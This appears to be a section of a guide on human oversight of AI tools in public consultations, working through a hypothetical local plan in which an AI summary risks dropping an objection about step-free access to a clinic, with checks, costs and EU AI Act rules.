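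People particularly disliked having AI summarise content, structure arguments and combine opinions, the tasks for which researchers tend to think AI is most promising. They rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking. Their doubts about summaries seem reasonable, since a summary can easily omit a rare objection, but their lack of concern about AI fact-checking is harder to defend because chatbots often disagree and seldom name a source.

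The respondents were judging something they hadn't tried, and people who say they would attend a meeting don't always go. Participants who used the Habermas Machine mostly liked it. Attitudes may also have changed since February 2025.

The survey compared AI with humans and did not test disclosure, so it doesn't show how much telling people about the AI would put them off. Saying nothing might keep a few more people in the room, but they wouldn't have consented to the AI and would have good reason to distrust the result if they found out. A better response is to describe each job the AI does and how it is checked: "Software will write down what your table says. Your table will correct the notes before you leave, and a person will read every objection." Nobody seems to have tested whether a description like this reduces the penalty. An organiser could do so by randomly sending people one of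 two truthful invitations, one of which describes the checks in more detail.

Practitioners often struggle to explain why they use AI, according to Chwalisz and colleagues, who call for guidance written for participants. They stress that this guidance should help people make an informed judgement and not push them to accept the AI.

People also need a real way to opt out. The council could offer tables with a human moderator and note-taker, and have a person analyse any comment whose writer doesn't want AI to process it. This also matters for the later checks, because if everyone who distrusts AI stays at home, the residents left to check its summary will be the ones most inclined to accept it.

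### A system card for the process

A fuller disclosure could follow the Democratic System Card, part of the Democracy Levels framework that Ovadya and colleagues designed for decisions about AI. The framework ranks a process by how much power the authority has handed over:

| Level | What happens to the public's conclusions |
|---|---|
| 0 | There is no public process, and the authority decides alone |
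| 1 | They inform the authority, which decides what to do with them |
| 2 | They take effect unless the authority amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | They bind the authority, if they are feasible |
| 4 | They bind the authority, and set conditions automatically trigger new processes |
| 5 | The public also controls when and how such processes take place |

One body can work at two levels. Meta's Oversight Board works at level 4 when it decides on individual posts and at level 1 when it advises on wider policy. The consultation on the local plan is at level 1, so a council that advertised it as "the residents' decision" would contradict its own card.

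The card covers thirteen dimensions of a process, with guiding questions for each, and ends with a judgement on the highest level of power the process deserves. For the local plan, the representation entry would list the groups that hardly took part. The legibility entry would show residents where to find the AI's instructions and how to look up which sentence covers their comment. The commitment entry would record what the council has promised to do with the results.

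The final judgement is probably the most useful part, because it connects how good the checks are to how much power the result has. If the process leaves out the clinic, a councillor at level 1 who hears about it from a neighbour can still vote against the closure, but at level 3 the result would bind her. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving a deficient process to a higher level can commit an authority to a badly made decision.

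The card's thirteen headings don't single out AI, so an organiser should add the AI's jobs, its instructions and the test results. The organiser also fills in the card, and could make its own work look better than it was. Even an honest organiser can't report that the clinic is missing without knowing it.

### During the discussion

If five supervisors cover 125 tables, each has 25 to watch and less than five minutes for each one in a two-hour discussion. Supervisors therefore need triggers that direct them to a table, such as the AI moderator writing more than the participants or introducing a number nobody has mentioned. The organiser should set these triggers in advance so that supervisors don't have to argue for stepping in.

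Some events, such as a participant bursting into tears, should bring in a person straight away. Chwalisz and colleagues say this happens fairly often in deliberations, and they doubt that an AI moderator could give people the space they need. A supervisor also needs the power to silence the AI at one table without asking the supplier. Pei and colleagues report that administrators on DELIBERATION.IO can pause a deliberation and watch response rates live. Response rates can reveal a technical fault, but not whether a recap has left out a topic such as the clinic.

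Participants can see when a recap misstates what they meant, so they need a simple way to object. A button marked "That isn't what I meant" could put the participant's own words into the record next to the recap, where neither the AI nor the group can edit them. Zaghouani's design allows 100 words to explain an objection and sets a target of four hours to resolve it. That target would suit a consultation that lasts weeks, but in a two-hour meeting somebody has to respond before people go home.

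### Ratification in practice

The best time to ask people whether a text represents them is while they still remember what they said. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes a tool built by Dembrane, a Dutch start-up, in which participants scan a code and record small-group conversations on their own phones. The software transcribes the conversations, finds themes and can produce an analysis for participants to challenge and refine before they leave.

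The company claims almost 3,000 projects in two years, with about 20,000 conversations and 6,000 hours of recordings, an average of 18 minutes per conversation. These figures suggest the method is practical, but they don't show how often participants found mistakes or whether their corrections changed the final report.

Chwalisz and colleagues, one of whom runs Dembrane, describe its use in a citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, where 40 members deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, each member received a facilitator-reviewed summary in their own language, which the group could use as a common starting point for revisions. This is a good use of AI, because people struggle to correct a text in a language they only half understand.

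Dembrane is also trying out maps that link arguments with similar meanings. Common arguments that combine several topics are in the middle, and unusual ones are at the edge. A list of the five main themes would leave out the clinic, but the map might show it as a small branch at the edge, where a resident could find it.

#### Tired participants

After two hours of discussion, many people will approve almost any text so that they can leave. The organiser can help by keeping the text short and asking specific questions. Eight people can check half a page about their own table in ten minutes, but they can't check a two-page summary of 125 tables when they heard only one. It is also better to ask "Which objection is missing?" than "Do you approve?", because a tired person can approve a text without reading it.

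#### Pressure to agree

People may approve a text because others have. Pei and colleagues report an experiment in which participants saw a chart of how others had answered a question about using the military against peaceful protest. The chart increased agreement across party lines that such protest deserves protection. This effect might be welcome on that subject, but a similar chart could make the 20 objectors feel that they should give in. An organiser should therefore hide the running totals until everyone has voted.

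The order in which people read material can also affect whether they feel represented. In a pilot study by the same team, some participants read comments that began close to their own view and gradually became more different. They felt better represented, and considered the process more legitimate, than people who read comments in random order, although the order gave nobody more influence. Opening a summary with what each reader wants to hear may raise approval just as easily, so everyone should see the same text in the same order.

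#### Absent groups

Consultation Guru points out that AI can help organisers understand the people who took part, but can't make the group more representative. Clinic users who couldn't reach the meeting can't correct its notes, so the organiser should send the draft to the clinic and to local disability groups, and give them the same right to object as the people who attended.

#### Votes and individual challenges

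Zaghouani suggests ratifying in stages. A random group of participants reviews the text, the organiser revises it, and everyone then votes, with a minimum turnout. Participants could force a reconsideration if, for example, 20% of them asked for one. With 1,000 residents, this would take 200 people, so the 20 clinic users could not force one on their own.

The same threshold would fail the minority in Zaghouani's own example, in which 12 of 200 people want wheelchair-accessible vehicles. One of them solves the problem by challenging a clause about "inclusive design" that misses the group's point, then choosing a better version from three that the software offers. Small groups therefore need individual challenges more than a veto.

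Her challenge worked because the draft had a clause about access that she could dispute. If the draft hadn't mentioned access, she would have had nothing to flag, so the form should have a separate box for missing points. It should also show each resident her own comment beside the sentence that supposedly covers it.

Someone also has to read the challenges. Zaghouani estimates that this would take staff 30 minutes for a process with 500 participants, which is less than four seconds per participant. This is realistic only if very few participants submit a challenge, so an organiser should plan for more time.

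### After the discussion

Before the draft goes out, an analyst should check the sources of every sentence and look for comments that no sentence covers. The other safeguards deal with objections that remain after the draft and mistakes that people find later.

A **minority report** lists unresolved objections in the objectors' own words, with the number of people who raised each one and a note on whether staff checked it. An objection should not need a minimum number of supporters to be included. Councillors wouldn't read 250 objections in random order, so the editor should start with those about possible loss of health care, safety or legal rights, even if only one person raised them. This is a judgement about importance, so a person from outside the project team should make it.

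An **appeal** gives residents a last chance to correct the text before the council votes. An official from another department should hear it and be able to delay the vote, because a correction made after the vote may be worthless. Weinberg also wants participants to see how the tool categorised and weighted their contributions. Without that information, most people wouldn't know they had anything to appeal against.

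An outside auditor needs the comments, drafts, instructions and logs. An auditor who sees only the final text and its sources will miss omissions. Weinberg suggests making a proper audit a condition of renewing the supplier's contract, which gives the supplier a reason to cooperate.

Oversight depends on records, so the council should keep the original comments, every draft, the model's name and version, and the reasons for each correction. Zaghouani warns that detailed records of who said what may discourage people from speaking openly. Staff can reduce this problem by separating names from comments early and deleting the audio once the appeal period ends.

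### The procedure in one table

The hours below are rough estimates for the local plan, with 1,000 residents at 125 tables and a two-hour discussion.

| Check | Overseer | Power they need | Cost | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before:** list the jobs AI may do | Lead official | Refuse a tool or switch off a feature | 3 hours | AI that staff use informally |
| Write and publish the instructions | Lead official | See and change the supplier's instructions | 5 hours | A lean in the model itself |
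| Test on an old consultation | Analyst who didn't choose the tool | Reject the tool | 10 hours | Problems that the old comments don't contain |
| Get consent and offer an opt-out | Lead official | Pay for human moderators | 4 hours, plus the moderators | People who stay away without giving a reason |
| **During:** watch the tables | Five supervisors | Pause the AI at any table | 10 hours | Errors between visits, or small shifts across all tables |
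| Take over when a trigger occurs | Three moderators on standby | Replace the AI at once | 6 hours | Trouble that sets off no trigger |
| Let participants object and check their table's notes | Residents | Put their own words in the record | 3 staff hours, 10 minutes per resident | Points that nobody at the table raised |
| **After:** check the sources | Analyst | Block the draft | 4 hours | Anything missing from the comments, or hidden under a vague heading |
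| Ratify the summary | Residents | Correct or reject the text | 8 hours | Errors affecting people who don't reply |
| Write a minority report | Editor outside the team | Publish without the team's approval | 3 hours | Objections that never reached the record |
| Hear appeals | Official from another department | Correct the text and delay the vote | 4 hours | Errors that residents don't know about |
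| Audit the process | Outside auditor | See all comments, drafts and logs | 20 hours | Problems outside the audit's sample and criteria |
| Keep records | Council archivist | Refuse to delete them early | 4 hours | Anything the software never recorded |

The checks would take 84 working hours in total, not counting the moderators for people who opt out. At the British government's usual rate, one analyst would need about ten weeks for 1,000 responses. If AI halves that time, as Cambridge's consultation team estimated for its own tool, it saves about 185 hours. The checks would use slightly less than half of the time saved.

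### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, as amended, requires human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk (European Commission, *Article 14*). Suppliers must design each of these systems so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, detect faults, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for relying too much on a system's output.

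These are useful powers, but Article 14 sets no standard for how many errors an overseer must catch. It requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as a face match. At least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

One high-risk category in the Act covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. It also covers AI used "in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution, which settles disputes outside court. *Recital 61*, which explains the reasons for this category, limits the dispute resolution part to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. *Clashing Frameworks*, an article on the Act and arbitration, gives the same interpretation.

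An AI that drafts an arbitration award seems clearly to belong in the high-risk category. Mediation tools are harder to classify. One that only schedules meetings between the builder and the café owner is almost certainly not high-risk, but one that tells them what a court would probably award may well be, because it applies law to facts and a signed settlement normally binds them.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), suppliers can't avoid a high-risk classification just by adding a human reviewer, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the reviewer doesn't change. Systems are exempt if they only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, or improve something a person has already finished, unless they also profile people.

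A good way to divide the work in a consultation is for a council official to write the summary and then ask the AI what is missing. This adapts an example about courts in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*. Software that drafts a judgment is high-risk, but software can be exempt if it compares a judge's own draft with the case file and points out factual questions the draft hasn't addressed.

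Most deliberation tools fall outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's draft treats the list of high-risk uses as exhaustive, and public consultation isn't on it. Using AI to summarise the key arguments for a judge could count as high-risk, but using it to do the same for councillors deciding on a road would not, because a council is not a court. This holds even if the councillors' decision cuts 20 people off from a clinic. A separate high-risk category covers AI meant to influence elections or referendums, such as an app that recommends a party to voters, but the Commission excludes tools that only collect and present information objectively. Unintended steering doesn't change a tool's classification, which depends on what the supplier intended the tool to do.

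The duties for the systems that are covered were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new date for this group as 2 December 2027. Data protection law applies in the meantime, and the Act has separate transparency rules for some AI systems. An organiser anywhere can also write the powers in Article 14 into a supplier's contract now.

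### The local plan from start to finish

Suppose the council follows the procedure and, in the test on an old consultation, the tool misses four of the ten planted objections. The lead official adds an instruction to list every specific objection, however rare, and reserves the last ten minutes of the discussion for each table to correct its own list.

On the day, the 20 clinic users sit at about 19 different tables. Some never mention the clinic. At one table, the AI moderator moves on to parking while a resident is still explaining her point. She presses the button and types, "Closing the road cuts off the only step-free route to the clinic." The supervisors are busy elsewhere and don't see this.

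In the last ten minutes, the residents check their lists. Suppose each clinic user has a one-in-four chance of getting the objection onto her table's list. On average, it will appear on five lists, and the chance that it appears on none of the 20 lists is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. If each has a one-in-ten chance, that risk rises to 12%. These figures assume that the clinic users succeed or fail independently. If the same software changed "clinic" to "accessibility" at every table, they would fail together, so the lists have to keep the residents' own words.

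With two objections per table, an official has 250 short entries to read, which takes about an hour and a half. Five of them mention the clinic, so she searches the written comments for more and walks the route to confirm that the clinic's other entrance has steps. Getting the objection into the summary has so far taken three hours of staff time and ten minutes from each resident, or about 167 hours in total for the residents.

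The source check finds that "most residents" should read "about half", but it wouldn't have caught the missing mention of the clinic. A manager then shortens the draft and folds the new sentence about the clinic back into "accessibility". Ratification gives residents a chance to catch this. If 30% of residents reply, and half of the clinic users among them notice the change and object, the council can expect three complaints, with about a 4% chance of getting none. If only 10% reply, the chance of getting none rises to 36%. Overall approval might be 98% in both cases, so the official must read the complaints as well as count the votes. She restores the sentence, and the editor also puts the objection at the top of the minority report.

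The table lists and ratification together take 11 of the 84 hours. The other checks deal mainly with different problems, such as invented claims or a moderator that steers the group. If a council has time for only one check, reading all 1,000 written comments is a serious alternative, and takes about 11 hours at 40 seconds per comment. But this would miss anything residents only said aloud. At normal speaking speed, 125 two-hour discussions produce over two million words, which would take one person about 150 hours to read.

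None of these checks would have worked if the clinic's patients had never heard about the consultation. Before the invitations go out, somebody should spend ten minutes on the phone asking the clinic how patients get there.
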